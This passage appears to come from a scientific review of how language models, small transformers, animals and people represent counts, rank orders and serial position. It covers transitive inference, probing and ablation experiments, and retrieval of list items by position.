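#### Which quantities produce a curve

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They averaged the hidden states for each value of five quantities. For the nesting depth of brackets and the column of a table, the first principal component explained more than 90% of the variation. The indentation of code needed two or three components, and the row of a table needed between one and four. The size of numbers in web text, measured by power of ten, needed four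 or five and showed no clear order.

Bassi and Tomar conclude that clean curves appear where a model can read the quantity from the token itself. This seems doubtful for bracket depth, because a bracket's depth depends on the brackets before it. Haiku's character count also has a clean curve, though it depends on the whole line so far.

The evidence for a bracket curve is weak. The probes were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53 to 57% accurate on new data. In the smaller Gemma model, the average states for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical, and only depth 0 was clearly different. A single component can therefore explain most of the variation by separating "no brackets" from "some brackets", even if the model keeps no count.

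The lack of order among numbers seems to conflict with the logarithmic scales that other studies found. But those studies placed each number in a few fixed sentences. In web text, numbers can be prices, dates or page numbers, and these different contexts may hide a common scale. Removing the main dimensions for each quantity made that quantity harder to read with probes, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the removal changed what the models write.

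A curve can also arise without a counting mechanism. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that regularities in text produce such shapes in word embeddings. For example, how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, which arranges the months in a circle. A representation's shape is therefore weaker evidence of counting than the effect of removing the representation.

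### A robot that learns to count

A recurrent network can keep a count in a way that looks more like an accumulator. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist visits up to ten balls one at a time. A recurrent network receives the images and the arm's positions, and learns to output the count and predict the arm's next position. With a tenth of the training data, its best version was 96.8% accurate, compared with 77.9% for the best network that received only images.

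In the recurrent memory, the units whose activity rises with number and those whose activity falls both follow the logarithm of the count fairly closely as groups (R² of about 0.9). The network's state also rotates by about 31° for each ball the robot counts, so ten balls cover most of a circle without completing it, and every count ends at a different angle.

The researchers attribute the advantage to learning with a body, but the arm's movements carried no useful information about number. When the researchers shuffled the arm positions that the network had to predict, so that they no longer matched the images, accuracy was 96.6%. The researchers suggest that predicting movement helps by constraining learning.

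The recurrent memory may be a simpler explanation. The robot visits each ball once, so a recurrent network could succeed just by counting steps, which it can do easily. The comparison network that received the whole sequence averaged its images, which discards the number of steps. Meck and Church separated number from duration in their experiments with rats, and a similar control would make the robot pause or revisit balls so that the number of steps no longer matched the number of balls.

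Much like young children learning to count, the robot's network mastered 1, then 2, then 3, and was almost always wrong about numbers it had not reached. It followed this order even when the large numbers came first in each round of training. The image-only networks, by contrast, were partly right about all ten numbers from early on, which looks more like estimation.

### Errors in counting

Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, could miscount objects in a picture in more than one way. The image network could give a rough estimate, as people do for more than about four items when they have no time to count, or the language model could step through the objects and skip or repeat some. Both produce more mistakes on larger sets, so an accuracy score cannot distinguish them, but the spread of the wrong answers can. Estimates should be close to the true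 number, with a spread that grows in proportion to it.

Language models fail at counting symbols in text quite differently from the way animals fail at estimating quantities. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants to count the items in sequences of one repeated item, such as "a, a, a". The models counted exactly up to a limit and then failed abruptly, often giving round numbers such as 500 or 1,000 even when these were far from the true count. Newer models often had higher limits. Changing the repeated character or the separator also moved the limit in several models, which an abstract counter would not explain.

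Dai and Fan examined the failure inside Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items and then settled on answers such as 60 and 100. While the model counted correctly, the count varied linearly along one direction in its hidden states, and this relationship stopped holding when the answers became wrong. Replacing the states of all the repeated items with states from a sequence of a different length changed the answer most when done in the middle layers, which suggests that the model builds its count across the items before passing it to the final token. Correcting the position along the single direction did not reliably fix wrong counts, so the model must use more than that direction.

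## Inferring rank from pairwise comparisons

A person who learns that Ann is taller than Bea, and that Bea is taller than Cal, can conclude that Ann is taller than Cal without seeing the two together. Psychologists call this transitive inference. An arbitrary picture doesn't show its rank the way a set of objects shows its size, so an animal or a network has to learn the rank from comparisons. It could place every item on an internal line and compare positions, or it could store the separate comparisons and chain them together when needed. Pairs far apart in rank are easier to judge than close pairs if the items are on a line, but harder if the comparisons have to be chained, because the chain is longer.

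### The task and its results in animals

*Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* describes the usual design of transitive inference experiments. An animal sees two pictures from an ordered list of seven, A to G, and earns a reward for choosing the one that comes earlier. During training, the animal sees only neighbouring pairs, such as AB and BC. The test covers all 21 pairs, 15 of which are new to the animal. The symbolic distance between two items is the difference between their ranks, so it is 1 for A and B and 3 for B and E.

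Squirrel monkeys were the first animals tested on transitive inference, with a list of five items. According to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, they did about as well on the new pairs as four-year-old children, and researchers have since reported some form of transitive inference in at least 20 species.

Some of the new pairs are poor tests of whether an animal has inferred rank. Choosing A always earned a reward during training and choosing the last item never did, so an animal can solve AC by picking whichever picture earned rewards more often. Each picture in between was right against one neighbour and wrong against the other, so in a list of five, BD is the only new pair that an animal cannot easily solve this way.

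*Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* used a list of six items, which has three such pairs. All four hens beat chance on BE, whose items are three ranks apart. On the pairs two ranks apart, two hens beat chance on BD and one on CE. Each hen had only 36 of these test trials, so a modest preference on the closer pairs could easily have gone undetected.

The hens' results fit a general pattern also seen in monkeys, rats, pigeons and people, who tend to be more accurate when the two items are further apart in rank (the symbolic distance effect). They also tend to do better on pairs that include an end item, though they could do so just by learning how often each item was rewarded, without knowing the order.

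### Why a line and a chain predict opposite errors

An animal that infers rank by chaining comparisons needs more of them for a more distant pair, so it should make more errors on those pairs. If it instead represents the items as positions on a line, distant items are further apart and noise is less likely to reverse their order. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that animals usually do better on distant pairs, which supports the line account.

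Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, put both strategies into formulas. They call reading from a line "geometric" and chaining "algebraic". If noise with standard deviation σ affects the difference between two ranks, then at symbolic distance d

accuracy on a line = Φ(d/σ)

A reasoner who chains starts from one of the two items, picks a direction at random and follows the stated comparisons. The search ends at the other item or at the end of the list, in which case the other item must lie the opposite way. If the search needs L steps and the reasoner gives up and guesses after K steps, then

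accuracy by chaining = ½ + ½ × P(L ≤ K)

The table uses their settings: a list of nine items whose first and last items never appear in questions, σ = 3, and K equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5.

| Symbolic distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a line | 63% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy by chaining | 100% | 85% | 82.5% | 80% | 77.5% | 75% |
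| Average steps when chaining | 0 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 |

More than half of the drop in accuracy for chaining comes between distances 1 and 2, because neighbours need only a lookup. A reasoner who looked up the stated pairs and guessed the rest would show a similar drop. Falling accuracy is therefore weak evidence of chaining unless it continues beyond distance 2. Response times are more informative, since a longer chain should take longer to follow.

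### When number supplies the order

The order of the pictures in these experiments is arbitrary, but sets of items are already ordered by number, so an animal that perceives numerosity could rank sets it has never compared. Brannon and Terrace (1998) tested this in *Ordering of the Numerosities 1 to 9 by Monkeys* with the two rhesus monkeys they had trained to put sets of one to four elements in ascending order.

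The monkeys saw each of 35 training displays many times and could have memorised them. Brannon and Terrace therefore showed 150 new displays once each, and the monkeys did as well as they had at the end of training. The researchers then presented pairs of sets with one to nine elements, rewarding correct choices only when both numbers were between 1 and 4. On pairs of familiar numbers, the two monkeys were right 94% and 92% of the time. On pairs of new numbers, 5 to 9, they scored 73% and 75%, and they did better when the numbers were further apart. Transitive inference cannot explain this success, because the rewarded comparisons had no numbers in common with the new pairs.

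Imprecise perception of number can account for most of the drop in scores on new numbers, so the drop does not mean that the rule transferred poorly. Under the standard formula for comparing sets, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.30 would get 90% of the familiar pairs and 74% of the new ones right, because the ratios between numbers from 5 to 9 are closer to one.

In *Shared System for Ordering Small and Large Numbers in Monkeys and Humans*, monkeys that had learned the ordering rule for 1 to 9 extended it to 10, 15, 20 and 30, and their accuracy and speed depended on the ratio of the two numbers. *1 < 2 and 2 < 3* reports that researchers could not train a rhesus monkey to follow the order 3, 1, 4, 2, which suggests that the monkeys relied on numerical order rather than just memorising a sequence of four categories.

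Pigeons can learn the ascending rule too. In *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, they scored 73.6% on pairs of new numbers, almost the same as the monkeys, though they took well over a year to learn shorter training lists.

### A line from neighbouring comparisons alone

When items are arbitrary, the learner has to work out their order from the comparisons. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gave one-layer transformers a version of the task used with animals, with lists of 10, 15 and 20 items. For the 15-item list, the network trained on 28 comparisons (each pair of neighbours in both orders) and was tested on 182 new ones.

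The network learned the neighbouring pairs almost at once and only later began to answer the distant pairs correctly. As it did so, the item embeddings moved towards a single axis, and their positions on that axis correlated with rank at 0.96. Even when accuracy was near its ceiling, the network's confidence, measured as the difference between the scores of the two answers, rose with symbolic distance.

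Singh explains the line with a simplified model. Each item i has a score sᵢ, its position along the direction from which the network reads its answer. Training requires neighbours to differ by at least a margin γ, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours short embeddings. Any part of an embedding that points away from the reading direction adds length without helping, so the embeddings collapse onto a line. The scores then solve this problem:

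minimise Σ sᵢ², subject to sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

For five items and a margin of 1, the solution assigns scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Adjacent scores differ by exactly 1 because a wider gap would push scores away from zero for no benefit. Training never compares the lowest and highest items directly, but their scores differ by 4. If confidence depends on the difference in scores, a symbolic distance effect follows.

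#### Why the ends stretch

In Singh's networks, the end items lay further out than equal spacing would put them. Singh argues that each end item has only one neighbour and so can drift outwards with a smaller penalty. This argument fails in Singh's own model. With equal gaps, the squares of the five scores add up to 10, and moving the top item from 2 to 2.5 raises the total to 12.25 without satisfying any further requirement. Moving an end item outwards by a given distance raises the total most, because its score is already the largest in size. The equal-gap solution already accounts for the end items having only one neighbour.

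The stretching does follow from a softer version of the problem. Singh trained the networks with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as a gap widens, though by less and less. Let l(g) be the loss on a gap g and c the strength of the weight penalty. Widening gap k slightly means raising every score above it, and at the optimum the benefit equals the cost:

−l′(gₖ) = 2c × (sum of the scores above gap k)

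For the scores −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the scores above each of the four gaps sum to 2, 3, 3 and 2. Widening a middle gap therefore increases the penalty more than widening an end gap, so the middle gaps end up smaller. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−g), and c = 0.039, the gaps are 1.44, 1, 1 and 1.44, and the scores are −2.44, −1, 0, 1 and 2.44.

This predicts that longer lists should stretch more, which Singh's three list lengths could test. For equally spaced scores with a margin of 1, the sum above gap k in a list of N items is k(N − k)/2. With 15 items, the sum is 7 at the ends and 28 in the middle, compared with 2 and 3 for five items. This also means end items can have an advantage without a better reward record.

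The simplified model leaves out how training proceeds. In Singh's networks, both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs peaked and then deteriorated. A model in which weight decay favours the line does not explain why training moves away from it. Singh chose the peak by accuracy on the test pairs and took the measurements there. Singh also did not alter the embeddings to test whether the network uses the axis.

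### Separate values for separate items

A network trained only on neighbouring pairs does not have to arrange the items along a line, because it could memorise each pair as a unit. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 theory by Samuel Lippl and colleagues, in which the outcome depends on the balance between additive and conjunctive representations. An additive representation encodes a pair as the sum of its two items, while a conjunctive one has features specific to the combination.

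A learner with a purely additive representation has to give each item its own value. If A's value exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1, then A's exceeds C's by 2, even though the learner never trained on that pair. A purely conjunctive learner has separate entries for AB and BC, so it has nothing that applies to AC. A mixture of the two should order the items along a line and give the trained pairs an extra advantage, as some experiments with people have found.

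According to Geerts and colleagues, a 2023 study by Stephanie Nelli and colleagues found that representations of ranked items lay along a number line, both in an artificial network and in people's dorsal frontoparietal cortex. This is evidence about how brain activity is arranged, but it does not show that people use that arrangement to choose their answers.

Recurrent networks can also learn the task. Kenneth Kay and colleagues (2024) trained them on a version that presents the items one after another. Thomas Miconi and Kay (2025) drew a new order for every sequence and let the network change its own connections during the sequence. The end of each sequence also included non-neighbouring pairs, so the network was trained directly on this kind of inference.

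### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

A transformer can learn an order during training and store it in its weights, or it can read an order from its prompt. Geerts and colleagues compared these two kinds of learning in small transformers, using lists of seven images. In one condition, the order stayed the same throughout training and the prompt contained nothing useful. In the other, every prompt gave a new order as a set of neighbouring pairs, and the question repeated one of those pairs.

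When the order was fixed, the network scored above chance on distant pairs and showed the symbolic distance effect and the advantage for end items. When the order was new, it answered neighbouring pairs correctly but was at chance on non-neighbouring pairs from the middle of the list, such as B and D. It had learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label.

Even this copying network did well on pairs that included A or G. The highest item is always the larger one in its comparisons, so its label is the same wherever the network copies it from. An advantage for end items is therefore poor evidence that a network represents the items along a line, as it is for animals.

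The network learned to copy because its training rewarded copying. When Geerts and colleagues also trained it on non-neighbouring pairs, it learned to infer new orders from the prompt, but without a symbolic distance effect. They then trained a network to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. Without any training on ranking, this network could make transitive inferences about new orders, and it did better on distant pairs and on pairs with end items. Practice with linear relationships seems to have led it to treat each item as having a value.

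Geerts and colleagues also asked seven language models to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle before answering. The number line led to better answers than the circle in every model except the smallest, especially when the order in the prompt conflicted with general knowledge. They did not examine the models' hidden states, so the result does not establish that the instruction created an internal line. The circle instruction may just have been confusing.

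### A reversed effect for new orders

Russin and colleagues tested people, small transformers and large language models on familiar and new orders. In the first human experiment, 40 people learned some aliens' preferences among seven pictures. They had 100 training trials with feedback, most of which also included clues about which picture in each of several pairs ranked higher. In the familiar test, grey boxes hid the pictures in the clues, so people had to rely on memory. The other test used new pictures, and the clues gave their full order.

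With each extra rank of distance, the odds of a correct answer rose by about a third for the familiar order and fell by about a third for new orders. Response times for new orders grew by about 23% per rank, from around 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair. Response times for the familiar order were between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds and did not depend reliably on distance.

Response times rose with distance for 39 of the 40 participants, which is the clearest sign that people chained the clues. Only 22 participants showed both accuracy patterns, in which accuracy rose with distance for the familiar order and fell with distance for new ones. The training trials also suggest that people changed strategy as they learned. In the first half, they were less accurate when the clues required more steps, but in the second half the number of steps hardly affected their accuracy.

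The small transformers showed the same reversal, but their training made this likely. Russin and colleagues taught them to write out intermediate comparisons, using worked examples that were longer for more distant pairs. In one of three other formats they tried, the network stated each new conclusion instead of copying comparisons from the prompt, and it needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs. The effect of distance therefore depends partly on how the network writes its steps.

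#### Language models without written reasoning

Russin and colleagues tested 22 open-weight language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, that had not been trained for the task. The familiar orders included countries by population and animals by body mass. For the new orders, the prompt listed height comparisons between people with common first names, scrambled so that order of mention would not help. Four models did no better than chance on the familiar orders. Of the other 18, 15 became more accurate on familiar orders as the distance between the two items in the order increased, but less accurate on new ones.

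The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so their errors on new orders cannot come from mistakes in written reasoning. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take before answering. But a model that found the stated pairs in the prompt and guessed at the rest would also do worse as the distance between items grew. The result shows that most of these models do not build a reliable line from a new prompt in a single pass, but not that they chain the comparisons internally.

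The familiar test also differs from the animal task because countries further apart in rank differ more in population. Russin and colleagues made each country on the list about 1.6 times as populous as the one below, so countries six ranks apart differed about eighteenfold. They chose this spacing so that one model would be near chance on neighbours and near perfect on the most distant pairs. Accuracy could therefore rise with distance even if the models don't represent rank and only compare populations, much as people compare digits by magnitude. The human experiment avoids this problem by using arbitrary pictures.

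#### Longer reasoning for distant pairs

Language models' answers after written reasoning are evidence that they can chain comparisons. Russin and colleagues stopped each model's reasoning at different lengths, up to 1,024 tokens, and asked for an answer. At each distance, they recorded the shortest length that reached 90% of the best accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models for which they could estimate this length, it was greater for new orders than for familiar ones, and it increased with distance on new orders.

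They also counted the inferences in the text two models wrote. Connecting two items d ranks apart requires d − 1 inferences, such as combining "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C". Both models made at least 90% of the inferences needed at every distance within 512 tokens.

Written reasoning can also go beyond a single chain. In one example, Qwen3-32B numbered all ten comparisons and joined them into longer and longer sequences, until it had written out much of the order, well beyond the two items in question. This would make later questions about the same list easier, though Russin and colleagues asked only one question per prompt.

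#### When the prompt contradicts general knowledge

In a second human experiment, each question gave eight statements ranking nine animals by weight, and people had to answer according to the statements. The statements matched the animals' real weights for 49 participants, while for 50 they gave a shuffled order that conflicted with what people already knew.

With the real order, accuracy rose with distance and the median response time was 1.9 seconds, barely enough time to read eight statements, so participants were probably answering from general knowledge. With shuffled orders, accuracy fell with distance and the median response time was 10.3 seconds.

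General knowledge still affected answers to the shuffled questions. For neighbours, people were right 95% of the time when the correct answer agreed with the real weights and 76% when it did not. At distances 2 to 6, they were right 83 to 87% and 56 to 61% of the time, respectively. Accuracy changed little after distance 2, so most of the reversal in accuracy comes from the difference between stated and unstated comparisons. Response times still supported chaining, because they increased with distance.

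The language models had similar trouble with reversed orders, even though the prompt told them to rely only on the comparisons given. In 81 of 110 cases, covering 22 models and five kinds of familiar order, their immediate answers were more accurate with the real order than with the reversed one. Accuracy on reversed orders improved with longer reasoning in 98 of the 110 cases.

Reasoning did not always stop models from using general knowledge. In one reversed problem, Qwen2.5-32B joined two correct chains with the claim that Texas has more people than Kansas. The claim is true, but it was not in the prompt, and Kansas ranked above Texas in the prompt's order.

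#### Erasing the rank direction

Russin and colleagues then looked for the mechanisms behind the two strategies. For familiar orders, they found the direction in the hidden states that best tracks an item's rank and erased each item's position along it at every layer. They also identified the attention heads that attend to the relevant comparisons in the prompt during reasoning, and replaced the outputs of these heads with averages.

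In both the small transformers and Qwen3-32B, erasing the rank direction made immediate answers about familiar orders worse but left answers after reasoning largely intact. Disabling the attention heads mainly harmed answers after reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, disabling 32 of the 4,096 heads was enough to do this, while disabling 32 random heads made little difference. The two strategies therefore depend on largely separate parts of the network, which is stronger evidence that they are distinct than the accuracy patterns alone.

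If a model ranks items by their positions on an axis, reversing those positions should reverse its answers. This happened in the small transformers, whose accuracy fell below chance. In Qwen3-32B, reversing the axis did not push accuracy below chance, and giving the items a new order along the axis shifted the answers only slightly towards that order. The direction clearly affects Qwen3-32B's answers, but these results make it doubtful that the model relies on that direction alone to rank items. It may store rank in several directions, or the edits may produce hidden states that later layers cannot use.

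Russin and colleagues compare the interventions with studies of damaged or drugged brains. Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, can impair rats' inferences about learned orders. Damage to the prefrontal cortex prevented patients from working out an order from scrambled statements. The comparison is loose because a brain lesion affects far more than one direction of activity or a few attention heads.

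Research on midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, suggests that the strategies compete. In a 2006 study, people who took it before learning an order did better on new pairs afterwards, though the study had only 11 participants per drug. Russin and colleagues found that a small transformer also tended to do better on new pairs from an order if the heads that read the prompt were disabled while it learned that order. Disabling random heads gave part of the same benefit, so the effect is not entirely specific to the heads that read the prompt.

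#### Which orders are worth learning

Building a line takes work in advance but reduces the steps needed to answer each later question. Suppose that learning one order takes the equivalent of 160 reasoning steps, reading an answer from a line takes one step, and chaining takes three steps on average. Answering 500 questions about a single order then takes 160 + 500 = 660 steps with a line and 1,500 with chaining. If the questions are spread over 100 orders, using lines takes 16,000 + 500 = 16,500 steps, while chaining still takes 1,500.

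This reasoning predicts that a learner should build lines for orders that keep recurring and chain comparisons when orders keep changing. Russin and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on 100 orders of the same items and varying how often each order appeared. When a few orders dominated, the networks remembered them well but could not handle new ones. When all the orders were equally common, the networks could handle new orders but did not remember the training orders well. When the frequencies were moderately uneven, they could do both.

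The same argument may explain why nobody has reported a reversed distance effect in an animal. In the standard task, an animal sees one order repeatedly and cannot see the comparisons when it answers. A fairer test would show an animal new orders with all the comparisons visible, as Russin and colleagues did with people.

### One axis or many

A brain or a model that represents items along a line might use the same line for every kind of order. Singh looked for a shared line in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and size words from "tiny" to "gigantic". Singh gave the model each item on its own and fitted a separate probe for rank to each of the three groups.

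The probes' directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with cosines below 0.2 (identical directions would have a cosine of 1). Singh concludes that the model uses a separate axis for each kind of order. The months fitted a line worst, with a correlation of 0.41 between position and rank, compared with about 0.81 for the digits. A poor fit would be expected if the months formed a circle, with December just before January, but it does not by itself show that they do.

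As with magnitude and parity, the near-right angles are weak evidence for separate axes, because unrelated directions in so many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Each probe was also fitted to only about a dozen items, so many different directions could have fit them, and the resulting direction depends partly on the items' other features. Two groups could therefore share an axis that neither probe found. A more informative test would be whether the direction fitted to digits puts the size words in order, or whether erasing it makes the model worse at comparing sizes.

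The human evidence does not settle the matter either. People show a distance effect for both digits and learned orders, and Nelli's group found that frontal and parietal cortex represent learned orders along a line. In monkeys, neurons tuned to number are also common in these regions. But two separate scales could follow the same rules and lie in the same region.

One reason to expect more than one axis is that items can rank differently on different attributes. Canada ranks above India in area but far below it in population, so a model that kept both orders on a single axis would have to change the countries' positions whenever the question switched between area and population. With separate axes, the same hidden state can hold both ranks, and the question only determines which one the model uses.

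## Remembering position in a sequence

Shuffling a list changes the ordinal position of its items but not their rank by height or price. Neuroscientists often use "rank" for both. Nieder and Dehaene (2009), for example, define numerical rank as the answer to "Which position?" rather than "How many?". But an animal can learn one kind of order without the other. In *Learned Representation of Implied Serial Order in Posterior Parietal Cortex*, monkeys learned the ranks of pictures without any cue from time or place, whereas a monkey repeating a random sequence can rely only on ordinal position.

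An ordinal position is also a small whole number, so a brain might represent it with the same kind of code as numerosity. *Counting on Neurons* describes both quantity and serial order as approximate magnitudes with a bell-shaped spread. If that is right, the eighth and ninth positions in a list should be harder to tell apart than the first and second.

### First items, last items and neighbours

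When people repeat a list in order, they recall the first items best (the primacy effect) and the last items better than the middle ones (the recency effect). A plot of accuracy against ordinal position, called a serial-position curve, is therefore bowed. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes bowed curves in several kinds of human recall and in recordings from monkeys planning sequences of arm movements.

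People also tend to swap items that were close together. Spoonerisms are a related error in which sounds at similar positions in different words swap places. *Toward Understanding the Brain Dynamics of Music* gives the example "hissed my mystery lesson".

A single noisy code for position could produce all of these effects. In such a model, each remembered item has a place on an internal scale, noise shifts that place, and the person assigns the item to the nearest position in the list. The table gives the resulting accuracy for a list of six, using an evenly spaced scale with noise of 0.6 of a step and a logarithmic scale with noise of 0.3.

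| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even scale | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Logarithmic scale | 88% | 63% | 43% | 33% | 26% | 62% |

The end items are recalled more accurately because each has a neighbour on only one side, so noise in the other direction causes no error. A recency effect therefore doesn't require a more precise memory of the last item. The logarithmic scale adds a strong primacy effect and a steady decline in accuracy up to the second-last position. On both scales, most errors are swaps with a neighbour.

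### Neurons and subspaces for position

In *Integration of temporal order and object information*, Ninokura, Mushiake and Tanji (2004) studied monkeys that had to remember the order in which objects appeared. Some cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex responded selectively to the first, second or third object, whatever it was.

A memory for order also has to link each item to its position. Matthew Botvinick and Takamitsu Watanabe proposed in 2007 that single prefrontal neurons do this by multiplying two signals:

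response = f(item) × g(position)

Here f is the neuron's preference among items and g is its tuning curve for position, like that of a number-selective neuron. A neuron that prefers a red square in second place fires strongly only when the item is a red square and its position is second. Their simulation reproduced people's better recall of first and last items. *Toward Understanding the Brain Dynamics of Music* describes a similar proposal, in which prefrontal cells get their position signal from a number map in the parietal cortex. This would let the brain store a sequence in which items repeat, such as ABACBD.

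Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, tested the multiplication idea on 5,325 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw two or three dots in turn, each at one of six places on a ring, and after a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds they looked at the same places in the same order. During the delay, the activity of the whole population was close to a sum with one term for each position:

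state = λ₁Q₁x₁ + λ₂Q₂x₂ + λ₃Q₃x₃

In this formula, x₁ holds the two coordinates of the first dot, Q₁ places them in a plane reserved for first items, and λ₁ sets their strength. The three planes were nearly perpendicular, so the population could hold three locations at once without mixing them up. A decoder trained on some sequences could read the locations in others, including sequences of a different length. The second monkey showed this structure less clearly for sequences of three.

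Some neurons preferred the same location at every position in the sequence, and only the strength of their response changed, as would happen if each neuron multiplied the two signals. Many others changed their preferred location. One, for example, preferred location 6 for the first dot and locations 3 and 4 for the third. Xie and colleagues conclude that the multiplication describes the population rather than its individual neurons.

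The planes for the second and third positions overlapped most, and those for the first and third overlapped least. This matches the monkeys' errors, which were mostly swaps between neighbouring positions and became more common at later positions. A logarithmic scale with nearest-position recall predicts a recency effect even for three items (88%, 63% and 75%), but the monkeys showed none. This is probably because the ring of locations also shrank with each position, so the last dot left the weakest trace.

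These recordings are correlational, as is a follow-up from the same laboratory. In *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) link oscillations in the frontal cortex to a process that assigns each incoming item to its position. This process was disrupted on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

#### Position in the human brain

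Hofstetter, Daghlian and Dumoulin (2026, *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing*) scanned ten people while a marker moved along a "snake" of 30 segments, stopping at each of the first seven. In eight of the ten, patches of parietal and premotor cortex each responded most to a particular position. Most of these patches were tuned to one of the first four positions, and those tuned to later ones responded to a wider range of positions. This broadening was modest in parietal cortex (a correlation of 0.28) and barely present in premotor cortex (0.06). The tuning did not carry over to letters of the alphabet shown one after another, so it does not seem to be an abstract code for order.

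Hofstetter and colleagues also showed still images of shorter snakes to a vision network trained to recognise objects. Of its 37,632 final-layer units, 345 passed the usual selection test for position at p < 0.05. That count is weak evidence, because about 1,700 units would pass by chance if their responses were unrelated to position or to the type of snake. The selected units kept their tuning on longer snakes and on snakes with segments of varying length, which is more persuasive. However, a classifier using these units to tell the first position from the others was only 54% accurate.

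### Steering a model along the order of mention

Language models also have to link items to positions when a prompt lists several facts. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on prompts that placed seven objects in seven boxes. One prompt began "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". Each prompt ended by asking what one of the boxes contains. They took the hidden state at the box's letter in the question and computed the principal components over 1,000 prompts. In the middle layers, the boxes lay along the first component in the order the prompt mentioned them.

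To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues asked about the first box and pushed its hidden state along the direction in equal steps. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map", the third object. Across six sets of prompts with different verbs, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its position. Dai and colleagues print three examples with six pushes each, and the model named the object at the intended position in 15 of the 18 cases and a neighbouring object in the other three.

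The direction mainly encodes order, not the link between object and box. Objects and boxes also lined up by order when the prompt mentioned them together without placing one in the other. The direction does not simply record how far into the text a word comes, because adding filler words at the start of the prompt shifted every token, but this shift had almost no correlation with the values along the direction. Similar directions appeared in Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Pythia. Dai and colleagues edited only the question, so their experiment does not explain how the model computes the order as it processes the list.

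### Where retrieval by position fails

With only seven boxes, order of mention explains most of what the model does. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extended the lists to 20 groups and tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used activation patching to separate three ways a model could find an answer.

In the original prompt of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the second prompt into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. They could then tell from the new answer what the copied state specified.

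| Mechanism | What the copied state specifies | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle, it determined only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the specified position, much as people and monkeys swap neighbouring items. The middle positions became less reliable as the number of groups increased from 3 to 20, and a probe was also less accurate at telling their hidden states apart.

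The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensate for this gap. The reflexive mechanism is needed because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the hidden state at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the state at "Tim" cannot include information about tea. To answer who loves tea, the model therefore uses a pointer to "Tim" stored at "tea", since it cannot search for a name already marked with "tea".

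Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed that this signal is a pointer by using a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer's target was not in the original prompt. Patching one layer later did, because by then the state contained the answer itself.

#### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

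score(i) = w_pos × (bell curve centred on the specified position) + w_lex (if i is the lexical group) + w_ref (if i is the reflexive group)

They fitted the weights and the width of the bell curve to Gemma 2 2B's answers after patching, in a task with three entities per group. The table shows how closely versions of the formula matched the model's next-word probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match.

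| Version | Question about first entity | About second | About third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Predicting from exact position alone does worse than treating every group as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one group and is often wrong. The reflexive mechanism matters most when the answer comes first in its group, and the lexical mechanism matters most when the answer comes last, as the account of backward attention predicts.

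Patching makes the mechanisms point to different entities, which an ordinary prompt does not. When the researchers made two of them point to the same entity, the model consistently gave the right answer. A model can therefore represent position imprecisely and still make few errors, as long as it can also find the answer by name.

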